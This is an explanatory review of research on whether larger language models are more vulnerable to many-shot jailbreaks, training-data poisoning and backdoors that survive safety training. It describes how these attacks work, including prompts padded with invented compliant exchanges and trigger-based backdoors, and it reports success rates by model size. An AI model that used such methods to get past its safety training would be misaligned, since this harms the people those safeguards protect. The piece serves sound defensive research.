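# Are larger language models more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaks, data poisoning and persistent backdoors?

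## How language models learn, and three ways to subvert them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building weapons, and attackers look for ways around that training. Models range from under a billion adjustable numbers to hundreds of billions, and researchers disagree on whether larger models are easier or harder to subvert. Much of the disagreement concerns how models learn, because each of the disputed attacks works by getting a model to learn something its developer did not want it to.

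### From raw text to an assistant that refuses

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. An algorithm sets these numbers during training. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a huge number of times.

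The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of training. Developers and data workers first collect text and clean it, filtering out duplicates and some harmful material. In the next stage, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" with a broad command of language and facts. A base model has no particular disposition to be helpful or safe, and a harmful answer may be a likely continuation of a harmful question.

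Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained parameters, using a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs requests with good responses, and the model learns to reproduce the responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, these are scored, and training shifts the parameters towards the kind of output that scored well. Often the scores come from a second model, which is trained on human raters' comparisons of pairs of responses to predict which one they will prefer.

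Safety training is the part of this later work that aims to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave well. Developers typically use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for both helpfulness and safety, according to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025). Safety training therefore adjusts the same parameters that hold everything else the model has learned, and later training can adjust them again. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that attackers can target safety training to recover capabilities the developer had tried to curb.

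### What it means to have more parameters

A model gains parameters when its designers add layers or make each layer wider. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts the parameter count of the standard design at about 12 × (number of layers) × (width)². In OpenAI's GPT-3 series (2020), one model has 24 layers of width 2,048, so the formula gives 1.2 billion parameters. Another has 40 layers of width 5,140, which gives 12.7 billion. OpenAI lists the two at 1.3 and 13 billion, and most of the difference is the table that converts tokens into numbers, which the formula leaves out.

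A network with more parameters can store more patterns and draw finer distinctions between them. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much computation to train on the same text.

"Scale" can refer to parameters, training data or computing power. Here it means the number of parameters unless stated otherwise. A model series is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases under one name and generation, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, where B stands for billions of parameters. Comparing models within a series is the natural way to look for an effect of size, since the developer and the general method stay the same.

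### Learning from the prompt

A model can also pick up a new behaviour from examples in its prompt, without further training. Suppose someone types "dog, chien; house, maison; bread, pain; water". A capable model will continue with "eau", even though the prompt never mentions French or translation.

This is in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, made it a central object of study. The paper sorted prompts by how many worked examples, or "shots", they contained: none (zero-shot), one (one-shot) or a few (few-shot). Its few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 examples, because that was how many fitted into GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens. A context window is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the typical window was around 4,000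 tokens at the start of 2023, and some later ones hold a million or more, the length of several long novels.

The model's parameters don't change during any of this. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, explains that the learning takes place at inference, meaning while the finished model is in use. This is possible because the probabilities for the next token depend on everything in the prompt. The internet is full of glossaries, tables and lists of questions with answers, and a network trained on them will have picked up that patterns tend to continue. "Learning" may not be quite the right word. The model in the example met plenty of French in pretraining, and the word pairs may only tell it which of its existing skills to apply. A newly invented substitution code, which the model could not have met in pretraining, would be a purer case of learning. Brown and colleagues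 deliberately use the term for both cases, and so does most of the literature.

A developer could instead fine-tune the model on word pairs, which would change its parameters. According to Brown and colleagues, fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Afterwards, the model might well answer a lone English word with its French equivalent, even with no examples in the prompt. Unlike the effect of a prompt, which ends with the conversation, this behavior would persist for every user until further training removed it.

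### Where the attacks enter

A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to produce what its safety training was meant to prevent. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills the prompt with tens to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. As in the French example, the model tends to continue the pattern in the prompt, but here the pattern is compliance, which conflicts with the safety training. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind Anthropic's article, notes that the basic version requires access through an API, the interface by which programmers send text to a model directly. Consumer chat applications do not let users insert a made-up conversation history. The requirement is easy to meet, since API accounts are ordinary commercial products. The attacker needs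 no influence over training, and the attack does not change the model for later users.

Data poisoning enters through the training data. Someone places harmful or corrupted examples among the texts from which a model will learn, and the training process does the rest. It can also happen without an attacker, when a developer curates data badly. The plausible culprits depend on the stage:

- In pretraining, anyone who publishes text on the web is a candidate. NIST points out that developers now commonly scrape data from a wide range of public sources, and that this increases the exposure of their models. The publisher cannot be sure that a scraper will collect the page or that the text will survive filtering.
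- In fine-tuning, a data contractor is better placed. Developers pay people to write and label examples, and the datasets are small next to a pretraining corpus. A contractor who supplied 500 of 10,000 examples would control 5% of the set, a share that no web publisher could hope for.
- Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own files. Such a customer chooses all of the data and can poison it at will, subject to whatever checks the company runs.

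NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training, but lists a few real cases. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay through their messages, and Microsoft withdrew it less than a day after release. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept training on what users sent, which made them much easier to poison than a model whose developer assembles the data before training.

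A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A harmless example is a model that always answers in English unless the request contains a certain code word, in which case it answers in French. Backdoors usually get in through poisoned data, so the people who could plant one are mostly those who could poison the data, with the important addition of a supplier who fine-tunes a model and passes it on for others to build on. Backdoors are a separate worry because they may survive later training. A developer who takes over such a model will normally train it further, but even safety training may not remove the backdoor, because training corrects errors that show up. If none of the new examples contains the code word, the model never answers in French, and the algorithm may have little to correct.

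Studies of data poisoning and backdoor persistence are easy to confuse. Poisoning studies measure how much bad data it takes to change a model. Persistence studies start with a model that already has a backdoor and measure how much of the backdoor remains after further training on unpoisoned data.

### Sample efficiency, and why larger models get more text

Sample efficiency is how much a model learns from each training example. If a small model needs 1,000 labelled film reviews to learn to tell praise from complaint nine times out of ten, and a larger model needs only 400, the larger model is more sample-efficient. Kaplan and colleagues measure sample efficiency by the number of training steps and data points a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and their paper is the one usually cited for the claim that larger language models are more sample-efficient. This is ordinarily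 an advantage, but the definition also covers learning from examples that the developer would not approve of.

One might conclude that larger models need less text. Developers in fact give them more, for a reason that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out at DeepMind. They asked how to divide a fixed budget of computing power between a bigger model and a longer training run. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. They modelled the final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, as

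L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E, A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can foresee every next word. The second term shrinks only as the model grows, and the third only as the text grows. A developer who keeps enlarging the model on the same text soon finds that the third term dominates and that the extra parameters buy very little. The computing cost is about 6 × N × D, so the two compete for the same budget. The best split turned out to be to raise both in roughly equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase into size.

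This leads to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. By this rule, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, and training it takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A model with 10 billion parameters needs ten times as much text (200 billion tokens) and a hundred times as much computation (about 1.2 × 10²² operations).

The rule also means that the same poisoned documents make up a smaller share of a larger model's training data. If the web contains 1,000 poisoned documents of 500 tokens each and both models train on all of them, the poison count (the number of poisoned examples) is the same for both. The poisoning rate (the poisoned share of the training data) is 0.0025% for the smaller model and 0.00025% for the larger.

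*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the ratio of twenty tokens per parameter an empirical calibration, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the DeepMind work, notes that the best ratio seems to be lower when the data are of higher quality. Developers also depart from the ratio. It minimises the cost of training, but a company with millions of users also pays every time the model runs. Because small models are cheaper to run, it can be worth training one on far more text than the rule suggests. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), OLMo-7B was trained on 17.5 times the recommended amount of text and Llama 3 70B on more than 10 times. The parameter count of a released model is therefore a poor guide to how much text went into it.

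### How researchers measure an attack

The more intuitive measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacked model behaves as the attacker intended. If a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 200 test requests, the rate is 15%. For a backdoor, the test inputs contain the trigger. The rate depends partly on who or what decides which answers count as harmful, which is usually another model when there are thousands of outputs.

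Negative log-likelihood requires no judge. The researcher chooses a harmful response in advance, finds the probability that the model assigns to it, and takes minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A response with a probability of 10% has a negative log-likelihood of 2.3, and lower values mean that the response is more likely. The probability of a response with many tokens is the product of the model's probabilities for the successive tokens, so its negative log-likelihood is the sum of their negative logarithms.

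Negative log-likelihood can detect changes that the attack success rate misses. If an attack raises the probability of a response from one in a million to one in ten thousand, 200 test outputs will almost certainly not contain it before or after the attack. The attack success rate stays at zero, but the negative log-likelihood falls by 4.6. However, the measure covers only one fixed wording. A model may give that wording a low probability and still produce the same harmful content in other words, so Ackerman and Panickssery treat the measure as a proxy for an attack's success.

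## Three views on what scale does to vulnerability

Researchers have argued for or assumed three answers to whether larger models are easier to subvert. The learning view is that they are, because they learn more from each example, including harmful ones. The dilution view is that larger models are harder to poison, because they train on more clean text. The recipe view is that the number of parameters alone predicts little, and a developer's training choices matter more. The views are partly compatible, and some researchers give weight to more than one.

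### The learning view

The training algorithm processes poisoned examples the same way as any others, so if larger models learn more from each example, they should also learn more from a given amount of poisoned data.

Two groups expect larger future models to be more vulnerable. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of many sizes on poisoned data, and write in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that the vulnerability "will likely increase with scale". Anthropic expects many-shot jailbreaks to work better on larger models unless developers find a fix that leaves the models' other abilities intact. It expects this because larger models tend to be better at in-context learning, at least on some tasks, and it regards the many-shot jailbreak as a special case of in-context learning. The condition on the fix is demanding, because if the same internal mechanisms pick up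 harmful and legitimate patterns from a prompt, weakening them also makes the model worse at following a customer's examples.

For the premise about training, Bowen and colleagues cite Kaplan and colleagues, who trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on web text and measured the loss on text held back from training. Their results fitted the formula

L = (N₀/N)^a + (S₀/S)^b

where N is the number of parameters, S is the number of training steps (with large batches of text at each step), and N₀, S₀, a and b are constants. Rearranging it gives the number of steps a model needs to reach a chosen loss:

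S = S₀ / (L − (N₀/N)^a)^(1/b)

A larger N shrinks the bracketed term that is subtracted from L, so S falls. In this sense, larger models are more sample-efficient. But the second term of the first formula is the same for every model size, so the larger model reaches the target sooner because its final loss is lower. That loss is an average over ordinary text, while an attacker cares about the narrower question of how many times a model must see one unusual document before learning its content.

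Studies of memorisation come closer to this. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it first given the preceding text. Larger models needed fewer passes over a set of Wikipedia articles to memorise 90% of it. This held when all sizes used the same learning rate, the setting that controls how strongly each example adjusts the parameters. The exception was among models that learned to fill in hidden words on this dataset, where smaller models memorised faster at first and larger ones overtook them only at high levels of memorisation.

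The measure also counts good guesses as memorisation, because a model that predicts English well will often rank the right word first without remembering the passage. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, avoided this problem by training models on random strings of zeros and ones, which have no patterns to guess from. Larger models still needed fewer repetitions. The researchers also found that memorising is partly a learned skill. When they replaced all the strings partway through training, accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had first risen. Their largest one-layer model, which had tens of millions of parameters, memorised some of the new strings after seeing them once. These networks were small, so the results show that the effect can occur, but not how large it is in a commercial model.

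*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern on ordinary text in models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model might memorise a passage after two or three exposures. *Democratizing AI* (2025) found that 70-billion-parameter models memorised a small share of documents after a single pass. A 405-billion-parameter model learned more slowly than the 70-billion ones, probably because the experimenters used the same training settings for every size.

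The learning view has a second part, that larger models also forget less, which would make backdoors last longer in them. The evidence for this part is weaker. Tirumala and colleagues showed partly trained models a batch of new text once, then resumed normal training. Memory of the batch dropped quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models. But the batch came from the same source as the rest of the training text, and a larger model would have predicted more of it correctly even without having seen it. Some of the difference is therefore likely to come from general skill at predicting text.

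Later studies of forgetting have produced conflicting results. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned models on one task after another and found that forgetting got worse between 1 and 7 billion parameters, perhaps because the larger models had more knowledge to lose. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted the questions that a model answered correctly before further training but incorrectly afterwards, and subtracted the changes that lucky guesses would produce. By this measure, larger models forgot somewhat less when developers trained them further on a specialised field or taught them to follow instructions. After heavy training on reasoning, no single factor explained the results. Fast learning does not guarantee remembering either, since the models that Nguyen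 and colleagues studied lost their original strings once training moved on to new ones.

If larger models learn more from each harmful example, they should also learn more from each example of a polite refusal, which might make them easier to protect. This would help less against backdoors, which safety training may not remove.

As an alternative to sample efficiency, Bowen and colleagues suggest that safety training might be easier to undo in larger models. They propose comparing how quickly models learn harmful and harmless behaviours. If larger models learn both faster than smaller ones, and by the same margin, sample efficiency would be enough to explain the trend. A wider margin for harmful behaviours would suggest that safety training plays a part.

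### The dilution view

Few people defend dilution as a theory about scale, but it follows from an assumption common in poisoning research until late 2025, that the attacker controls a certain percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, spell out this implication to challenge it. They cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data, and a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset.

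Larger models are trained on more data, so a fixed percentage of that data is more text. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 0.1% of the data for a model with 1 billion parameters is 20 million tokens, or 40,000 documents of 500 tokens each. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the attacker needs 400,000 documents. If the required percentage is constant, poisoning gets harder in direct proportion to the amount of clean text, and the largest models are the safest.

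The percentage may matter because a model has limited room for the details of individual documents. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), a model of a given size retained the least about any one text when the dataset was largest. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly. They pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, after inserting book passages, biographies and test questions a known number of times. Models memorised the same inserted text better when the rest of the dataset was smaller. Wei and colleagues recommend enlarging the dataset to dilute sensitive material such as passwords.

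This is good evidence that dilution exists, but it concerns memorised text rather than deliberately planted behaviour. It also compares datasets of different sizes for the same model. For larger models to be safer, the extra clean text must outweigh whatever they gain in sample efficiency. Suppose the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs rises in proportion to the amount of clean text and falls in proportion to how much the model learns from each document. An attacker would then need five times as many poisoned documents for a model with ten times the parameters, ten times the text and twice the learning per document. If the model learned ten times as much per document, the attacker would need the same number as before.

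The argument from limited room has another problem. Nguyen and colleagues, like several earlier groups, found that the amount a model can memorise grows roughly in proportion to its parameters. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the training text does too, so the room per token is the same at every size and gives larger models no extra protection. If a developer trains all the sizes in a series on the same text, the larger models have more room per token, and dilution gives them no advantage.

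A backdoor may also be unusually hard to dilute, because clean documents rarely contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues propose that an attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents, and report that about the same number sufficed at every model size they tested.

Dilution offers no protection against a many-shot jailbreak, or against a customer who chooses the whole of a fine-tuning dataset.

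### The recipe view

Two models in the same series seldom differ only in size. The developer may have used different learning rates, given the smaller model more text per parameter, or put more work into the larger model's safety training. The developer may also have distilled the smaller model, training it to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Any of these differences could make the larger model look more or less vulnerable. On the recipe view, a trend across sizes reflects one developer's training choices, and another developer's models could show a different trend.

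Support for this view comes mostly from exceptions and concessions in work on the other two views. Bowen and colleagues, who expect vulnerability to grow with scale, found the opposite trend in Google's Gemma 2 series. They suggest that distillation may be the reason, or that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually vulnerable and the larger ones not unusually resistant. Anthropic tried several kinds of fine-tuning against many-shot jailbreaks and found no lasting solution, but leaves open that a qualitatively different training process might work.

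Memorisation also varies with how a model is trained. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) compared several openly released model families and found that memorisation rose steadily with size, but at significantly different rates across families. More capable models did not always memorise more. Wei and colleagues found that models can forget sensitive text from early in pretraining if it does not appear again, and they advise developers to put such text first. Developers can do this without changing the number of parameters, but to use it against poisoning they would need to know which text is poisoned, which is difficult.

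The recipe view is the hardest to refute, because almost any odd result could be attributed to some undocumented difference in training. To make the view useful, its proponents have to identify a specific part of the training recipe and show that changing it changes vulnerability when the number of parameters is held fixed. The view would also be much weaker if developers with very different methods kept finding the same trend. A few exceptions would not refute the learning view, provided that larger models are more vulnerable on average.

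### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions that experiments can address:

1. **Do larger models learn faster from harmful examples in a prompt?** The learning view predicts that they do, at least where larger models are better at in-context learning in general.
2. **Can safety training stop this?** If harmful and ordinary in-context learning share the same mechanisms, a developer may only be able to delay the attack or accept a less useful model. Supporters of the recipe view would expect some change in training to do better.
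3. **Do larger models learn more from the same poisoned examples?** Researchers can fine-tune every model on an identical dataset, so that the poison count and the poisoning rate are the same for all of them. Differences in clean fine-tuning data then can't explain the result.
4. **Does clean data dilute poison?** Here the learning and dilution views conflict directly. The dilution view predicts that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs will grow with the dataset. On the learning view, greater sample efficiency could cancel the increase or reverse it.
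5. **Do backdoors last longer in larger models?** They should if larger models forget less. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive later training as inconclusive.

The answer may differ by attack, since a model that learns quickly from a prompt can also lose a backdoor quickly. Even if larger models proved more vulnerable to all three attacks, the cause could be their training recipe rather than their size. A customer choosing between two models in a released series only needs to know whether the larger one is more vulnerable, and comparing them shows this. But a developer who wants to know whether the next, larger model will be more vulnerable needs experiments that separate the effect of size from that of the recipe.

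## Do larger models learn faster from harmful examples in a prompt?

Most of the evidence that larger models learn faster from harmful examples in a prompt comes from a single study, which Anthropic presented in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Most of its experiments used Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. The researchers showed that many-shot jailbreaks work, found a formula for how success grows with the number of examples, and fitted the formula to models of different sizes. The size comparison is the least documented of these results, and later experiments on other developers' models have partly supported and partly contradicted it.

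### What the attack achieved

The researchers used three kinds of test. In one, the final request was for help with something harmful, such as weapons or disinformation. In another, it was a yes/no question from a set used to test for traits such as psychopathy. The third used 568 innocent questions, and the attack succeeded if the model replied with an insult.

Anthropic reports that the attack did not work on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256. With 8 examples, the model gave harmful answers to at most about 1% of harmful requests in any category. With 32 examples, the rate was between 4% and 18%, depending on the category. With 205, it ranged from 39% for violent or hateful content to 73% for deception, and it had not levelled off even though those prompts were close to 70,000 tokens long. Insults took fewer examples. About 8 were enough for the model to insult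 the user more than half the time, and 256 took the rate above 90%.

The researchers tested several companies' models only on the personality questions. Around 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the psychopathic answer nearly every time. This shows that the weakness is not limited to one company's models, but it reveals little about the effect of size. Llama 2 70B has ten times as many parameters as Mistral 7B, but the two come from different developers, and when both are close to 100%, the test can't show which is more vulnerable. Yes/no questions are also easy to attack, since the attacker only needs to change one word of the output.

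### The power law and the size experiment

To study the effect of adding examples, the researchers switched from success rates to negative log-likelihood (NLL), which registers changes even while the attack is still failing. They averaged it over many requests and found that it followed a power law:

NLL = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. The intercept C sets how unlikely the harmful response is at the start, and equals the NLL after one shot if K is zero. The exponent α sets how fast added shots make the response more likely. K is the floor that the NLL would approach as the attacker added more shots. When K is zero, doubling the number of shots always divides the NLL by the same factor, so the results form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and a larger α makes the line steeper. A positive K makes the line flatten out as the number of shots grows.

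To test the effect of size, Anthropic compared five models from the Claude 2.0 family, labelled from "tiny" to "huge" and all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. It fitted a power law to each model's results. The larger models tended to have larger exponents and to need fewer shots to reach a given chance of success.

An invented example shows how much the exponent matters. Suppose that two models both have C = 4 and K = 0, so that each gives the harmful response a probability of about 2% after one shot. The attacker wants a probability of 50%, which is an NLL of 0.69. Solving the formula for n gives

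n = (4 / 0.69)^(1/α)

If the smaller model has an exponent of 0.3, the attacker needs about 350 shots. If the larger model has an exponent of 0.5, the attacker needs about 34, roughly a tenth as many. The gap widens as the attacker aims for a higher probability. To reach 90%, the attacker needs about 180,000 shots for the smaller model, too many for any ordinary context window, and about 1,400 for the larger one, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

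The real experiment is hard to check. Anthropic did not disclose how many parameters the five models have, and it published the fitted lines as a graph without listing the exponents. It did not identify the test in the graph or its caption. The main text refers readers to an appendix for results on insults, but that appendix covers the psychopathy questions and two harmless tasks. The researchers claim only that larger models learn faster in context "on many tasks". The finding is direct evidence for the learning view, from models that one company trained in broadly the same way. But nobody outside the company can use it to calculate how much the exponent rises when the number of parameters doubles.

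### A faster learner or a head start?

The same appendix contains results that point to a different account of size. They come from an older series of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers looked for one formula that would cover every size at once, and arrived at

NLL = A × (1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + B × (1 + N/N₀)^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters and the other six letters are constants. The first term falls as the attacker adds shots. It resembles the simple power law, except that n₀ delays the fall, which gives the formula a sensible value at zero shots (the simple law goes to infinity there). The second term depends only on size and takes the place of K. The exponent α is the same for every model.

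This formula fitted two harmless tasks well, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school-level maths problems). On these tasks, larger models started ahead and stayed ahead, but they did not learn faster from examples.

Both accounts imply that a larger model needs fewer shots, but they differ in how the gap between models behaves as prompts get longer. In another invented case, the first term falls from 4 to 1 as the attacker adds shots, and the second term is 1.0 for a small model and 0.2 for a large one. The small model's NLL falls from 5.0 to 2.0 and the large model's from 4.2 to 1.2. The gap stays at 0.8, so the large model always gives the response 2.2 times the probability that the small one does. If the large model had a larger exponent instead, the gap would change as the prompt grew. With the exponents of 0.3 and 0.5 from the earlier example, the gap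 is zero after one shot, widens to about 0.7 after 13, and then narrows as both NLLs approach zero.

The difference matters to a developer because safety training could cancel a head start by making the harmful response less likely initially, whereas a larger exponent would overcome any such margin once the prompt was long enough. There is also little reason to expect the head start on maths problems to carry over to harmful requests. A larger model starts ahead in maths because it is better at maths, but how likely it is to answer a harmful request at the start depends heavily on how its developer trained it to refuse.

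An analyst can easily mistake one account for the other. Suppose the true exponent in the invented case is 0.5 for both models, so that 16 times as many shots reduce the first term from 4 to 1. An analyst who ignored the second term and drew a straight line through each model's two points would get an exponent of 0.33 for the small model and 0.45 for the large one. The large model would seem to learn faster, even though both learn at the same rate. Anthropic does not state whether it fitted K or set it to zero for the five Claude models, so this remains a possible explanation.

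The psychopathy test, the only one in the appendix that concerns harmful behaviour, is evidence against a shared exponent. The six-constant formula failed on this test, and the researchers had to fit each model size separately. Support for a shared exponent therefore comes only from two harmless tasks.

*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a similar joint formula for 12 Llama 2 models that uses training computation instead of the number of parameters. The tasks were arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation. The first few examples produced most of the improvement, and further ones helped more in arithmetic than in the other two. The benefit of extra examples therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so results from maths problems are weak evidence about jailbreaks.

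### Is the attack ordinary in-context learning?

The experiment on model size covers one family of models. Anthropic expects the same result in other models because it regards the attack as in-context learning, and larger models tend to be better at that.

The researchers tested whether the attack works like other in-context learning by giving Claude 2.0's base model worked examples from six harmless question sets, covering logic, trivia and common sense. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the target answers also followed power laws in these tests. A shared mechanism is plausible, since the same kind of curve describes the model learning to answer trivia questions and learning to insult people.

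The researchers also worked out a simplified mathematical model in which a power law has to appear. It processes a prompt in three steps:

1. The early layers of the network condense each example into a list of numbers, v.
2. One attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier in the text, takes the average of these lists over all n examples.
3. The later layers combine this average with the final question and produce an answer.

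If the examples are a random draw from some larger pool, their average differs from the average of the whole pool by an error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Errors in opposite directions push the chance of success up and down by roughly equal amounts, so to a first approximation they cancel. What remains comes from the curvature of the relationship between the average and the chance of success, and it is proportional to the square of the error. The expected chance of success is then

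P(n) ≈ P(∞) + c/n

where P(∞) is its value with unlimited examples and c is a constant. The distance from the final value shrinks as 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

Simple averaging can produce such a curve, but the exponent in this toy model is 1 for a network of any size, so it cannot explain why larger models would have larger exponents. The researchers did not check whether real models work this way.

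The similarity of the curves also doesn't prove that the mechanisms are the same. Power laws appear in many unrelated processes, and a model's predictions generally improve with more preceding text, whatever the text is about. Other researchers have fitted or explained the same behaviour differently. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) treats the model as a reasoner updating its beliefs, and *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats the examples as a form of implicit fine-tuning. Showing a shared mechanism would require finding the parts of the network that pick up harmless patterns, disabling those parts, and checking whether the jailbreak stops working.

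Whether larger models learn better from a prompt depends on the kind of prompt. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports that, across seven models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters, random text in a prompt swayed the predictions of larger models more, but false statements swayed them less. Harmful examples could plausibly resemble either case, because a larger model may learn the pattern faster but may also be better at recognising that it should not follow it.

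### Size comparisons on openly released models

Outside researchers have run similar experiments on models that anyone can download. Ackerman and Panickssery reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, but testing a single model size cannot show an effect of size. *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the NLL of unsafe answers fell with added shots in every model tested, with diminishing returns. The share of unsafe answers generally rose, but Gemma 2B gave fewer of them at 32 shots. The researchers tentatively attributed this to the model's small size, which would fit the learning view.

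Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, measured how often models of several sizes gave harmful answers. They selected 50 harmful requests that models refused when asked directly, and placed up to 512 harmful exchanges before each one. The longest prompts were about 128,000 tokens, the most that the models accept. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful. The table gives the attack success rates for prompts that opened with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant.

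| Model | 256 shots | 512 shots |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | under 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 78% |

The two developers' models show opposite trends. Larger Qwen models were far less vulnerable, while the attack succeeded on only the largest Llama model. With 50 requests, these differences are too large to be due to chance. The researchers repeated the test with two other opening instructions meant to weaken refusals, and the models ranked in the same order at 512 shots.

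Of the two smaller models also tested, Llama 3.2 1B resisted harmful examples much as the other small Llamas did. With prompts of around 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave harmful answers to about 40% of requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

*Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) tested a related attack that inserts invented dialogue but does not depend on large numbers of examples. Success rates followed a more regular pattern, rising with model size in most of the openly released series, with Llama 3 as the exception.

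Kim and colleagues' results may have more to do with very long prompts than with learning from examples. Nearly all the successes in the table came with the last doubling, which filled the context window. In a further test, under one of the instructions meant to weaken refusals, the researchers varied the length of the examples. Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers to 88% of requests after 128 examples of about 1,000 tokens each, but to 4% after 128 examples of about 250 tokens. A law that depends only on the number of shots cannot explain this difference. Longer examples do give a model more to learn from, but Qwen2.5 7B showed almost the same jump, and the researchers conclude that the length of the prompt matters more than the number of examples.

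If so, the opposite trends could reflect how well each model handles prompts near its limit. The sudden failure of Llama 3.1 70B at full length looks much like that of Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers used an add-on technique so the Qwen models could handle prompts this long, and it may have worked less well on the smaller ones. The Qwen results would then be a poor test of whether larger models learn faster, and the Llama results would be weaker support for the idea.

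Two studies also disagree about Llama 3.1 8B. Kim and colleagues found that harmful examples had no effect on it under the ordinary instruction, even with 512 of them, while Ackerman and Panickssery found it highly susceptible with 48. The two teams used different harmful requests and marked the turns of the invented conversation differently. Ackerman and Panickssery used the model's own special markers, while Kim and colleagues used plain-text labels. The markers may explain the disagreement, since Ackerman and Panickssery found that removing them was enough to stop the attack on three of their four datasets. If changing the labels can affect a model's susceptibility this much, a ranking of models by size could also depend on the format the experimenter chose.

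The choice of measure also makes this question harder to answer. Kim and colleagues report that on Llama 3.1 8B the NLL of harmful responses fell steadily as shots were added, while the success rate stayed close to zero. They argue that NLL is an unreliable measure for long prompts because it tends to fall with any added context. This criticism applies to the size experiment with the Claude models, which relied on NLL. A larger exponent need not mean more harmful answers at the prompt lengths people can use. However, a model with a success rate of zero may still be approaching the point where it starts to give harmful answers.

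### Does it matter what the examples contain?

Kim and colleagues replaced the harmful exchanges in many-shot jailbreaks with ordinary questions and answers, essays or meaningless dummy text. These replacements often worked as well as the harmful examples or better, particularly on the Llama 3.1 models. If many-shot jailbreaks worked through in-context learning, the harmful examples should have worked better, because only they contain the pattern that the attacker wants the model to continue. The researchers infer that the models' safety training simply becomes unreliable in long contexts, and that the models were not learning a harmful pattern.

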